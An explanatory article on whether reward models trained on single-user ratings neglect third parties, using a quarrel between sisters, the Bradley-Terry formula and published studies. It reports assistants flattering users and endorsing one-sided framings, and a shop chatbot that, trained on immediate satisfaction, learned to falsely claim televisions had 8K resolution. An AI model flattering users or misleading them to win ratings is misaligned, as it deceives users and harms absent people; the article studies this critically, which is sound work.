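# Do reward models trained on single-user ratings neglect effects on other people?

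## How one person's rating trains an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that companies first train to predict text and then train further to answer people usefully. In part of that further training, a person compares two answers or gives one a thumbs up, and the company uses many of these ratings to adjust how the assistant writes. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Normally one person rates each answer, from the point of view of the user who asked for it. But advice about a marriage, a flatmate or a colleague also affects people who never see it.

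### From a quarrel to a training signal

Suppose a user writes that her sister refused to help with their mother's move, that the two sisters shouted at each other on the phone, and that she now wants to leave her sister out of the family holiday. The assistant shows her two replies, and she picks Reply A. It tells her that her anger makes sense, that she has carried more than her share, and that she deserves a holiday without the stress. Reply B is also kind, but it asks what reason her sister gave and whether something else was going on in her sister's life that week.

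Her click records the conversation so far, the text of the two replies, and which one she chose. Interfaces often collect more, but little of it is used in training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built an early assistant. Raters could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. The training data shows that the user preferred reply A to reply B, but not why, and the sister's opinion was never collected.

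A company cannot put a person behind every answer that an assistant produces during training, so developers build a substitute. They fit a reward model, which is a model trained on ratings to predict how well an answer would be rated. It takes a conversation and a reply as input and gives a single number as output. The standard way to fit it uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

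P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater who compares the two replies picks A. The reward model's score for reply A, given the conversation before it, is r(A), and its score for B is r(B). The symbol σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is any number and e is the constant 2.718... The function turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every score would change no prediction.

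Training fits the reward model to the user's choices by correcting its scores. Suppose the model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The formula then gives A a probability of σ(−0.5), or about 0.38. Because the user chose A, the training procedure applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of 0.38 and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that r(A) rises and r(B) falls. A less probable choice causes a larger adjustment. All conversations share those internal numbers, so this one choice also slightly changes the scores of replies to other users about their sisters, and perhaps about their bosses and ex-husbands.

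Bai and colleagues began with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness. The resulting model's predicted probabilities very closely matched raters' choices in comparisons held out of training. The method aims for this accuracy, but it also raises the worry about third parties, because a model that accurately predicts raters' choices will neglect effects on other people if the raters do.

Compressing a choice into one score always simplifies it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, lists ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind such a score: they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions "squashed into one number". The user may have felt some discomfort about her sister and picked A anyway, but the score holds only the net result.

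In the last step, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the comparisons, with methods such as direct preference optimization. Both routes learn from the same human judgments, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats them together, and a company's choice between them makes no difference to the sister.

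### Whose standpoint the rating records

The user in the example is a live user, someone who rates her own conversation. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, collects ratings of this kind. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes using one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad). The models' names appear only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site ranks models, so it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models, whereas reward modeling applies it to single replies. Companies also collect similar votes inside their own products. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some companies use these votes to train later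 models and others only to evaluate models. Live users are useful as raters partly because people now ask about so many subjects that hired annotators may not know the topic, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025).

A role-playing rater is a paid worker who rates as if they were the user. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset ("HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless") came from such workers. They wrote chat messages asking for help or advice, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Bai and colleagues told them to consider whether a reply was a thoughtful and reasonable attempt to "directly help me", or to draw out information that would make helping easier. The instructions added that helping with a difficult personal situation might involve empathy and understanding, and that the assistant should never condone obviously bad behaviour. A worker who describes a quarrel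 with a sister may have made it up, and no one will act on the advice, so the rating is an estimate of what a user would want. Flagrant harm to other people entered the training data through a separate task, in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies, such as help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful one.

An outside rater judges an exchange under instructions to take a broader view than its user would. Large public datasets of such ratings are hard to find. The nearest, though only a partial fit, is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected from 3,603 annotators in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The annotators first judged replies to prompts written by a language model, so they were not rating answers to their own requests, but they then wrote prompts themselves. Throughout, the instructions told them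 to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company or others might value, which is nearly the opposite of asking them to consider everyone affected. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) suggest that these annotators may still have judged in a more value-conscious frame of mind than an Arena voter picking a favourite. The three datasets do differ in how much they reward agreement with the user.

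An annotator's click can mean different things depending on how the task is worded. Coyne contrasts asking annotators what they think most people would find offensive with asking them whether a system should be able to produce an output at all. One could likewise ask an annotator which reply they would want to receive, or which would be best for both sisters. It also matters who does the rating. Lambert records an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies, since separating the two jobs might reduce flattery. Separating them is hard in a live conversation, because someone has to pick a reply on the spot for the conversation to continue.

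"Single-user", then, describes the standpoint that a rating records and has little to do with the number of raters. Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to see how far people disagree about the same replies. But if each person reports which reply they would like to receive, the ratings still record users' preferences. Adding another thousand raters would measure those preferences more precisely, but it wouldn't record the sister's. The user's standpoint doesn't have to be selfish. A user might pick B because she loves her sister, and the sister's interests would then reach the reward model, though only as far as the user noticed and cared about them.

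### What else goes into training

Human ratings are now one of several sources of training data. Companies also generate training examples from written principles, which they set out in documents they call constitutions or model specifications. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe this as a common part of current training but say that human feedback "continues to play a central role".

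AI judges supply another part of the signal. A language model takes the human rater's place and compares or scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This is much cheaper than collecting human ratings, and Lambert reports that many teams new to the method skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Whether the sister's side counts then depends partly on the rubric. Her side may still count for no more than it did with a human rater because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a judge applying a value such as supportiveness can end up rewarding deference to the user.

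Some tasks don't need a judge. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g as the user requested, and the answer that passes becomes the preferred one. Advice about a family quarrel has no correct answer to check against, so training on checkable tasks can teach an assistant little directly about handling quarrels. Personal advice therefore depends more heavily on ratings, rubrics and written principles.

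Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Researchers studying what raters reward must therefore rely mostly on public datasets like the three above, which may not resemble the data companies use today.

### People outside the conversation

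The sister is a third party, meaning a person affected by an answer who is neither the user nor the rater. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the related term "non-user" for people who do not operate an assistant but whom it involves through information about them, through sensors in a shared room, or through its outputs and actions. They trace many of the resulting problems to a "single-user assumption", which organises an assistant's information and authority around one primary person. Their category also includes someone whose voice a device merely picks up, who would count as a third party here only if an answer affected them.

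Economists call such an effect an externality, a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision, such as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The sister had no part in choosing between replies A and B, but she is harmed if A encourages the user to exclude her. Externalities can also be good. If B leads to a phone call and an apology, the sister benefits. The record includes neither effect on her.

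Much of the relevant evidence concerns a neighbouring problem, social sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, define it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of oneself that a person tries to keep up in front of others. An assistant can do this by praising or endorsing the user's actions, viewpoint or self-image, or by holding back a correction the user needs. The definition includes agreement with factual errors, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France, as a special case. But the paper focuses on cases where no one can look up the answer, such as when a user asks how to approach a "difficult" coworker and gets advice that takes the coworker's difficulty for granted.

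Social sycophancy and neglect of third parties overlap but are not the same. Lavish praise for a bad poem may hurt only the poet, while an unflattering answer about how to break a lease can still leave a flatmate with the whole rent. Affirmation is also a fault only when it is excessive. If the sister did behave badly, reply A might be fair to both of them. This point is central to how Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure sycophancy. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation does not warrant it.

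### What "systematic" means

Every set of ratings contains errors, because some people click carelessly or misread a reply. Suppose that 70 per cent of people in the user's position would choose A. In a sample of a hundred, the observed share will typically differ from 70 per cent by four or five percentage points, in either direction. In a sample of a million, it will typically differ by less than a twentieth of a point, and the score difference r(A) − r(B) will be close to 0.85, the value at which the formula gives 70 per cent. More data remove errors of this sort because they have no consistent direction.

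Now suppose the same people would have split evenly if they had known what A would do to the sister and had given it due weight. The correct score difference would then be zero. A million more ratings from the user's standpoint would make the reward model's estimate more precise but no closer to zero. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a systematic error, which shifts scores in one direction and persists however much data of the same kind is added. More careful raters would not necessarily remove it either. *Users as Annotators* proposes estimating how attentive each user is and filtering out poor labels, which should reduce the noise, but attentive users still report their own preferences.

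The question is therefore whether ratings made from the user's standpoint, on average, score answers that harm third parties too high and answers that benefit them too low, in a way that more such ratings would not correct. The answer could be no, because the errors might scatter in both directions, or raters might be so put off by unkindness towards an absent person that they overcorrect. The mathematics of training does not determine the answer in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a result by Shapira and Benade on the closely related case of sycophancy, which preference training can increase or reduce depending on the bias in the comparisons it uses.

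Calling 70 per cent "too high" also assumes a standard, and people disagree about how much the sister's interests should count in a conversation she isn't part of. Someone who thinks an assistant should be loyal only to the user might find nothing wrong with that figure.

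## The case that single-user ratings leave other people out

Several researchers have argued that an assistant trained to satisfy its user will give the sister's interests too little weight when it advises on the quarrel, because the harm to her is an externality.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make this argument about AI systems in general. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two can differ because of externalities, which are effects on people other than the operator. In one of their examples, a developer, Mark, builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system already does what Mark wants, so modelling his wishes more accurately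 would not reduce the polarisation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise counts an assistant as misaligned if it favours the user at society's expense, for example by allowing the user to dominate other people.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) brought the argument to preference training in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that calls for language models "optimized for our well-being". They write that developers now optimise for the current user's satisfaction, and that "effects on other people, shared facts, and group-level patterns remain mostly invisible". Nearly every measure that developers optimise, from RLHF ratings to interface tests, concerns the individual user, and developers examine collective effects afterwards, if at all. Most of the paper's examples concern whole societies, such as polarisation and the loss of a common stock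 of facts. The sister's case is smaller, but it fits the argument better because one identifiable person is harmed.

Few researchers have studied people in the sister's position. Chen and colleagues collected 118 cases of risk from 58 studies of assistants that involved someone besides their main user. Of the 123 roles they recorded for those other people, 100 belonged to people who dealt with the assistant directly, for instance by sharing an account or receiving its messages. Only 23 belonged to people who, like the sister, did not. So the case for a bias rests more on reasoning about what a rating contains than on measured harm to people outside the conversation.

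### Three gaps

A user's rating can leave out a response's effect on someone else, such as her sister, because the user doesn't know about the effect, has little reason to give it weight, or rates the response before the effect happens.

The user knows what her sister said on the phone but may not know what kind of week her sister was having. The assistant knows even less, because it has only the user's account. Its replies can widen this information gap. Sharma and colleagues examined Claude conversations that could have left users with false beliefs, and found that the beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Most of the users then built on what the assistant had endorsed. If an assistant tells the user that her sister probably doesn't care about the holiday, the user will expect her sister to be less hurt by being excluded, whether or not that is true.

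Knowing more would not necessarily change the rating, because the user also has a motive to prefer Reply A. It tells her that she is right, which she enjoys immediately, while her sister bears the harm. A user could hear her sister's whole story and still pick A because she is angry. Anderson and colleagues argue that ratings of single replies put too much weight on soothing the user and accepting her framing, and they cite experiments in which sycophantic models lowered people's intentions to act considerately towards others. A role-playing rater has less at stake, since nobody is excusing the rater's own conduct, but the rater's job is to choose as the user would.

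The timing gap arises because users normally rate a reply before they have acted on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation just after it ends and again when an email on a similar subject appears. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust in the answer changed in 40 of these conversations and fell in 32. Harmfulness ratings changed in 15, always towards more harm, though chance could still explain this pattern in so small a sample. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them pointed out that the policy no longer applied. Since 69 per cent of the conversations were about homework and very few were about relationships,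 the study is better evidence that people revise their ratings than that they do so out of concern for others.

The participant learned of the mistake because a colleague wrote back. A hurt sister may say nothing, and then the user's rating a month later will be no lower than her first. Feedback from Claude users fits this pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that thumbs up were less common than average in conversations where users had acted on the assistant's words and often regretted it, but more common than average where users had adopted a false belief, usually without realising it.

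### The quarrel in numbers

A simple example shows how these gaps change a reward model's scores. Suppose reply A is worth 2 to the user and −3 to her sister, while reply B is worth 1 to each of them. The units are arbitrary but the same for both sisters, so the values can be added. Reply A totals −1 and reply B totals 2.

The user's rating does not follow the total. Suppose that her satisfaction with a reply is

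user's payoff + λ · p · (sister's payoff)

The weight on others, λ (lambda), is how much she counts a gain or loss to her sister relative to her own, from 0 for not at all to 1 for equally. The share seen, p, is the fraction of the effect on her sister that she perceives when she rates. The motive gap lowers λ, while the information and timing gaps lower p. If the reward model learns her satisfaction exactly, its scores are

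r(A) = 2 − 3λp

r(B) = 1 + λp

and the difference is

r(A) − r(B) = 1 − 4λp

The Bradley-Terry formula turns this difference into the share of comparisons that A wins.

| Weight on others (λ) | Share seen (p) | r(A) − r(B) | Comparisons A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 5% |

The 60 per cent in the second row is the most troubling figure. A user who counts her sister's feelings half as much as her own is hardly selfish. If she could see everything that would follow, she would choose A only about a quarter of the time. But she sees less than a third of it, so she chooses A in most comparisons even though it does more harm than good.

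The same reasoning works for any pair of replies. If Δu is the user's payoff from A minus her payoff from B (here 1), and Δs is the same difference for her sister (here −4), the ratings give a score difference of Δu + λpΔs. Counting the sisters equally would give Δu + Δs, so the ratings favour A by (1 − λp) × (−Δs) too much. When λp is below 1, this error is systematic because it always favours whichever reply is worse for the sister.

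Readers who think the sister should count for less than the user can replace the 1 with their own weight, w. The error is then (w − λp) × (−Δs), and the argument holds as long as raters give third parties less than that weight in practice. With w at 0.5, the right figure for A would be 27 per cent, so 60 per cent would still be far too high. With w at 0, there is nothing to correct. Because the payoffs and the values of λ and p are invented, the model establishes the direction of the error but not its size in real ratings.

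The error could also grow during training, because the reply itself affects how much of the effect on other people the user sees. Suppose reply A also says that her sister will probably be relieved to be left out, and the user believes it. She no longer sees any harm in A, but she still sees 0.3 of the good that B would do. With λ at 0.5, the score difference rises from 0.4 to 0.85, and A wins 70 per cent of comparisons instead of 60. Training will therefore push the assistant towards the reassuring version, even though it is no better for either sister.

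### More ratings of the same kind

More data cannot correct a systematic error, and here it would make the developer more certain of the wrong winner. With λ at 0.5 and p at 0.3, a sample of 100 comparisons would put B, the right winner, ahead by chance about one time in fifty, while a sample of a million would essentially never do so.

Testing the reward model on held-out ratings would not reveal the problem, because those ratings come from users with the same view of their sisters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a parallel argument about raters' state when they judge. A systematic shift in their preferences enters the learned reward and changes the relative odds of different replies, and standard evaluations would miss it. The shift can also persist after a language model replaces the human raters, because that model can pass its own leanings on to the next one.

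*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained on pooled ratings has the same average effect on people's welfare as a lottery that answers each request by following the choice of one rater drawn at random. The proof assumes that a weighted sum of fixed features can express each person's preferences, and that the requests in training resemble those in use. In the quarrel, the lottery would produce reply A 60 per cent of the time, and a developer who trained harder towards high scores would get it more often. The lottery never draws the sister, because she rated nothing in this conversation, so her interests affect the outcome only through λp.

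*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Recruiting a perfectly representative group would remove that distortion, but its members would still be rating as users, so their ratings could still neglect effects on other people.

### A reward model for each user

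Some researchers want to stop pooling ratings altogether. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that if 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49 per cent prefer another, a single reward model must disappoint many of them. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, first learns a set of features that matter to raters in general. It then uses a few comparisons from a new user to work out how much that user values each feature. The user's personal reward score is the weighted sum:

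r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here x is the conversation, y is the reply, φ (phi) is the list of features, and w_h is the list of weights for user h.

Personal reward models would suit users better, but they would remove a protection that pooling gives to third parties. In a pooled model, considerate raters influence the answers that inconsiderate users receive. Suppose 60 per cent of users have a λp of 0.5 and the other 40 per cent have a λp of 0. A wins 45 per cent of comparisons overall, so B gets the higher score, and an assistant that always gives the higher-scoring reply will give B to everyone. The total payoff per quarrel is then 2. With a reward model for each user, the inconsiderate 40 per cent receive A, and the average total falls to 0.8.

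This change is an improvement by the standard that Barreto and colleagues use, which is how often users would prefer the reply the system picks for them. That figure rises from 55 to 73 per cent, but it does not include any effect on the sister.

Personalisation can also help third parties. If 60 per cent of users were inconsiderate, the pooled model would give everyone reply A, for a total of −1 per quarrel. Personal models would give the considerate 40 per cent reply B instead, raising the average to 0.2. Personalisation is therefore worse for third parties overall only where the pooled ratings would have protected them. In both versions, though, personal models give inconsiderate users reply A, so the sisters who most need protection don't get it. A personal model would also learn from people's ratings of their own conversations, where the motive gap is widest. How strongly real assistants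 respond to information about their users has to be tested experimentally.

### Rating after the consequences

One remedy for the timing gap is to show raters the outcome before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this with simulated outcomes in *RLHS*, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main test, set in a shop, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see, then decides whether to buy. A language model works out the result, such as the television not having 8K, and the customer rates the service only after seeing this result. The rest is ordinary preference training.

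Hindsight helps because an immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which a chatbot can raise by exaggerating. The simulated outcome does not depend on how the chatbot described the product, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is imperfect, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

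The researchers trained two small open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with and without hindsight. Without it, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, and one model learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that lacked it. The researchers also recruited 200 people to shop with either an ordinary version of Llama 3, trained without hindsight, or a version trained with it. At first, both groups were about equally satisfied, rating the ordinary model 3.74 out of 5 on average and the hindsight model 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ordinary model's rating dropped to 2.65, while the hindsight model's stayed at 3.71. People regretted their decision 64 per cent of the time with the ordinary model and 23 per cent with the hindsight model.

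A simulation of the quarrel might show the sister hearing about the holiday from a cousin and staying away at Christmas. For a user with λ at 0.5, raising p from 0.3 to 1 would cut the share of comparisons that A wins from 60 to 27 per cent. But a user with λ at 0.2 would still choose A in 55 per cent of comparisons after seeing everything, because seeing the consequences gives her no new reason to care about them.

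The shop is also an easier case than a family for two reasons. The simulator had a table of each product's true features, whereas a simulator of the quarrel would have only the user's account of her sister, so the information gap would remain. Liang and colleagues also define the value of an outcome as its value to the user, and a simulation built to measure that need not include the sister's suffering if she keeps it to herself. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of advice on everyday problems, has the same limit. Its raters imagined someone following the advice for several months, then ranked the replies by their "longer-term impact on the person seeking help".

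Anderson and colleagues go further than a change in timing. They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that is trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. Training could reward conversations that ended in less regret, or use a signal that is easier to collect because it needs no follow-up, such as whether a reply invites the user to consider another person's perspective. That signal would favour reply B, which asks about the sister's reasons. They also propose explicit constraints on harm to others.

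The user could still leave the mode off or overrule the assistant when it disagreed with her, and an angry user may be the least inclined to ask for a coach. Anderson and colleagues make the mode optional to avoid paternalism, which is a reasonable concern when advice affects only the person who asked for it. But this advice also affects the sister, who can't turn the mode on. Unless the constraints on harm applied in every mode, the sister would benefit mainly when the user chose to be challenged, or when the user's own well-being included a good relationship with her.

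### When the argument fails

As that last possibility suggests, the argument's main weakness is that it depends on a conflict of interest. If reply A led to a rift that made the user miserable too, it might be worth 0 to her instead of 2. The score difference would then be −1 even if she didn't care about her sister, and she would choose B in 73 per cent of comparisons, provided she foresaw the rift. Many requests involve no conflict. Someone who asks how to apologise to a colleague usually wants the colleague to feel better, and someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula may affect nobody else. In such cases Δs is zero or has the same sign as Δu, and the ratings favour the right reply.

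Where interests conflict, the better reply can still get the higher rating if raters care enough about the other person and see enough of the effect on them. In the quarrel, B gets the higher score once λp exceeds 1/4. A user with λ at 0.5 needs to see more than half of the effect on her sister, and one with λ at 0.3 needs to see more than five-sixths. The threshold is the user's gain from choosing A divided by the sister's loss, so it is low for severe harms. If the sister's loss were 20 instead of 4, a λp just above 0.05 would be enough. If it were only 1.5, λp would have to exceed two-thirds, even though A would still do more harm than good. Advice that would ruin someone is therefore more likely to be rated down than an ordinary one-sided verdict on a relative or a flatmate.

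Passing the threshold puts B ahead of A, but by too little. With λp at 0.5, B leads by 1 point, whereas it would lead by 3 if effects on other people counted as much as effects on the user. A more flattering or better-written version of A, worth an extra 1.5 points to the user, would score higher than B at that λp.

Finally, a developer can add the missing term from another source. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, set out the general form of this correction. They take the cost that an organisation is trying to minimise, add a penalty for each harm to outsiders and subtract a credit for each benefit:

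total cost = internal cost + γ · (harm to outsiders) − δ · (benefit to outsiders)

The weights γ (gamma) and δ (delta) are positive numbers. One of their examples is a company that assigns employees time slots at the water cooler, which shortens the queue but ends the conversations that helped people work together. The formula is simple, but someone has to estimate the harm and choose the weights. For the quarrel, that means estimating how much the exclusion would hurt a woman the developer has never heard of.

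Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to avoid choosing every weight by hand. A developer sets a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, then maximises total welfare within that limit. This gives extra weight to exactly the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested the method on the preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Ordinary pooled training left some annotators worse off than choosing between replies at random would have. The floor limited those losses but lowered the average somewhat. To protect someone this way, the developer must know that person's preferences, which the annotators had supplied but the sister has not.

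Companies may already supply part of the missing term by training for harmlessness and using written principles. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models (its name for reward models of this kind), which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out replies that take over a user's judgement, for instance by declaring who is right when the user asks. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and found that using the preference model to select high-scoring ones barely changed how often such replies appeared. Users had given a thumbs up more often to conversations of this type, so the preference model was more neutral than raw user feedback, but it did little to discourage the behaviour. The experiment measured harm to the user's own judgement, and a preference model that is neutral about that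 harm could still reward or penalise reply A for its effect on the sister.

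## The case that ratings and safeguards already protect other people

The argument from externalities depends on the assumptions that ratings reflect little concern for anyone but the user, and that nothing else in training makes up for this. Both assumptions may be wrong. Users may care about the people a response affects, paid raters work under written instructions, and companies now train assistants on principles that mention third parties.

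### What raters bring to the quarrel

Most people who complain about a sister still want to be on speaking terms with her next year. A user who has known her sister for decades can often guess how a reply will affect her, so the user may see more of that effect than the assistant's one-sided information suggests. Bai and colleagues did not measure how much weight their raters gave to relatives, so this part of the case rests on common experience of families.

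Role-playing raters aren't angry with the sister, so they may notice that reply A is one-sided. Anthropic asked its raters to reward an assistant that was helpful "in the same way that a friend or subject-expert would" be, and a good friend sometimes asks what the sister's reason was. Some of the tasks that Anthropic suggested for the helpfulness data also benefit third parties directly. One was to have the assistant turn an angry email full of curse words into a friendly one, which benefits the recipient even though the rater marks only which version is more helpful.

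The drawback of this detachment is that when a worker invents a sister, there are no facts about her life to discover, such as a hard week, so the worker can consider only the effects on her that they happen to imagine. Those workers were also few. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of Anthropic's data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63 per cent of the time, so the workers were not simply reproducing the company's view of a good reply.

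### What OpenAI told its raters

The best-known public instructions for raters come from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained to follow users' requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that they hired about 40 contractors who did well on a test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful replies. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt.

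For the final evaluations of the model, OpenAI defined a harmless reply as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people. Read literally, this definition covers the sister, since exclusion from a family holiday is a social harm. OpenAI also asked these raters to look for kindness and consideration towards other humans, and told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks.

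The order was the opposite during training, however. Ouyang and colleagues write that they then "prioritize helpfulness to the user", because doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions that they left to later work. The instructions most favourable to third parties therefore applied only to the ratings used to test the finished model.

Even the evaluation instructions told raters to focus on the user in hard cases. If two replies were similarly helpful but harmful in different ways, raters had to ask which was more likely to harm an end user, on the assumption that end users would feel the effects most. In borderline cases, they had to ask which reply they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them with the task. A rater who applies that test to the quarrel imagines being the angry sister rather than the excluded one.

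OpenAI at first asked raters directly whether a reply was potentially harmful. It dropped the question because answering it took "too much speculation" about what people would do with the reply. Raters instead checked for more specific faults, such as violent content, contempt for a protected group, or harmful advice. Raters face the same information gap, because they see only the text, and the harm to the sister depends on what the user does after reading it.

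Few of these ratings could have concerned family quarrels, because OpenAI's contractors labelled only about 1 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as requests for a moral judgement. Most comparisons had a single rater. Ouyang and colleagues listed "the broader population who may be directly or indirectly affected" among the people with a stake in the model, and suggested that raters from a minority group might deserve extra weight when a text mainly affects that group. They also acknowledged that InstructGPT usually did what the user asked, even where this could lead to harm.

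Instructions to raters have probably improved since 2022, but outsiders can't easily check. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that professional workforces now produce the ratings for the most popular models, following detailed documents that set out priorities and unusual cases. His example of such a document is still the one for InstructGPT. A company could easily tell its raters to consider absent relatives, but it would have to think of doing so. Lambert warns that developers often don't think to include some biases, such as sycophancy, in the criteria they give raters.

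### A separate dataset for harm

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues used separate instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from a task in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for harmlessness.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness ratings alone. Some of this protection extended to people outside the conversation. In a sample that Bai and colleagues published, someone asks how to poison a girlfriend, and the assistant answers that it can't provide that information.

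This result supports the defence of current training because it shows that a developer can add protection for other people. But it also means that the helpfulness ratings had not provided that protection on their own.

The quarrel between the sisters would have gone into the helpfulness data, because the user is asking for advice and not trying to provoke the assistant. But a reward model trained on both datasets gives every reply a single score, so what it learned from the harmlessness data might still apply. If it has learned to score contempt low, it may give a low score to a reply that sneers at the sister. Reply A, however, is warm and sympathetic and sneers at no one, so it would probably look harmless next to the replies that workers provoked on purpose.

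### Principles that mention third parties

Written principles can also protect third parties. *Constitutional AI* introduced a training method in which people rate replies only for helpfulness, and an AI model judges harmlessness by applying the developers' principles. Those principles can cover effects on other people, such as a user's sister, even if no rater thinks of them.

Anthropic now relies on a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says it plays "a crucial role in our training process". It distinguishes the people Claude acts on behalf of, such as users, from people "whose interests Claude should give weight to", such as "third parties in the conversation". The sister is discussed in the conversation but takes no part in it, though the wording doesn't exclude her. The constitution also says that when ethics and helpfulness conflict,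 Claude should generally put ethics first.

The constitution gives defenders of current training their best argument, because Askell and colleagues mostly prefer good judgement to fixed rules. A general disposition to treat people fairly needs no minimum amount of harm before it applies, so it covers a family holiday, which a rule against helping poisoners does not. But Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to respect the user's right to decide "things within their own life and purview", and a family holiday is within both the user's purview and her sister's. They don't specify how much weight the sister should get, so a weight of 0.1 would satisfy the wording as well as 0.9.

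OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), puts more emphasis on the user, describing the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists preventing "serious harm to users or others" among the company's goals. The rules that no user can switch off mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. Avoiding sycophancy is a default, which a user or developer can override.

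OpenAI explains this restraint by saying it does not want to settle moral questions for everyone. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The Model Spec allows a reply that simply drafts the plan, but not one that first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Future smokers are third parties too, and they could be harmed far more than the sister.

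The Model Spec may help the sister indirectly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. The user's belief that her sister won't mind missing the holiday is an unsupported premise, and an assistant that questioned it for the user's sake would also help the sister.

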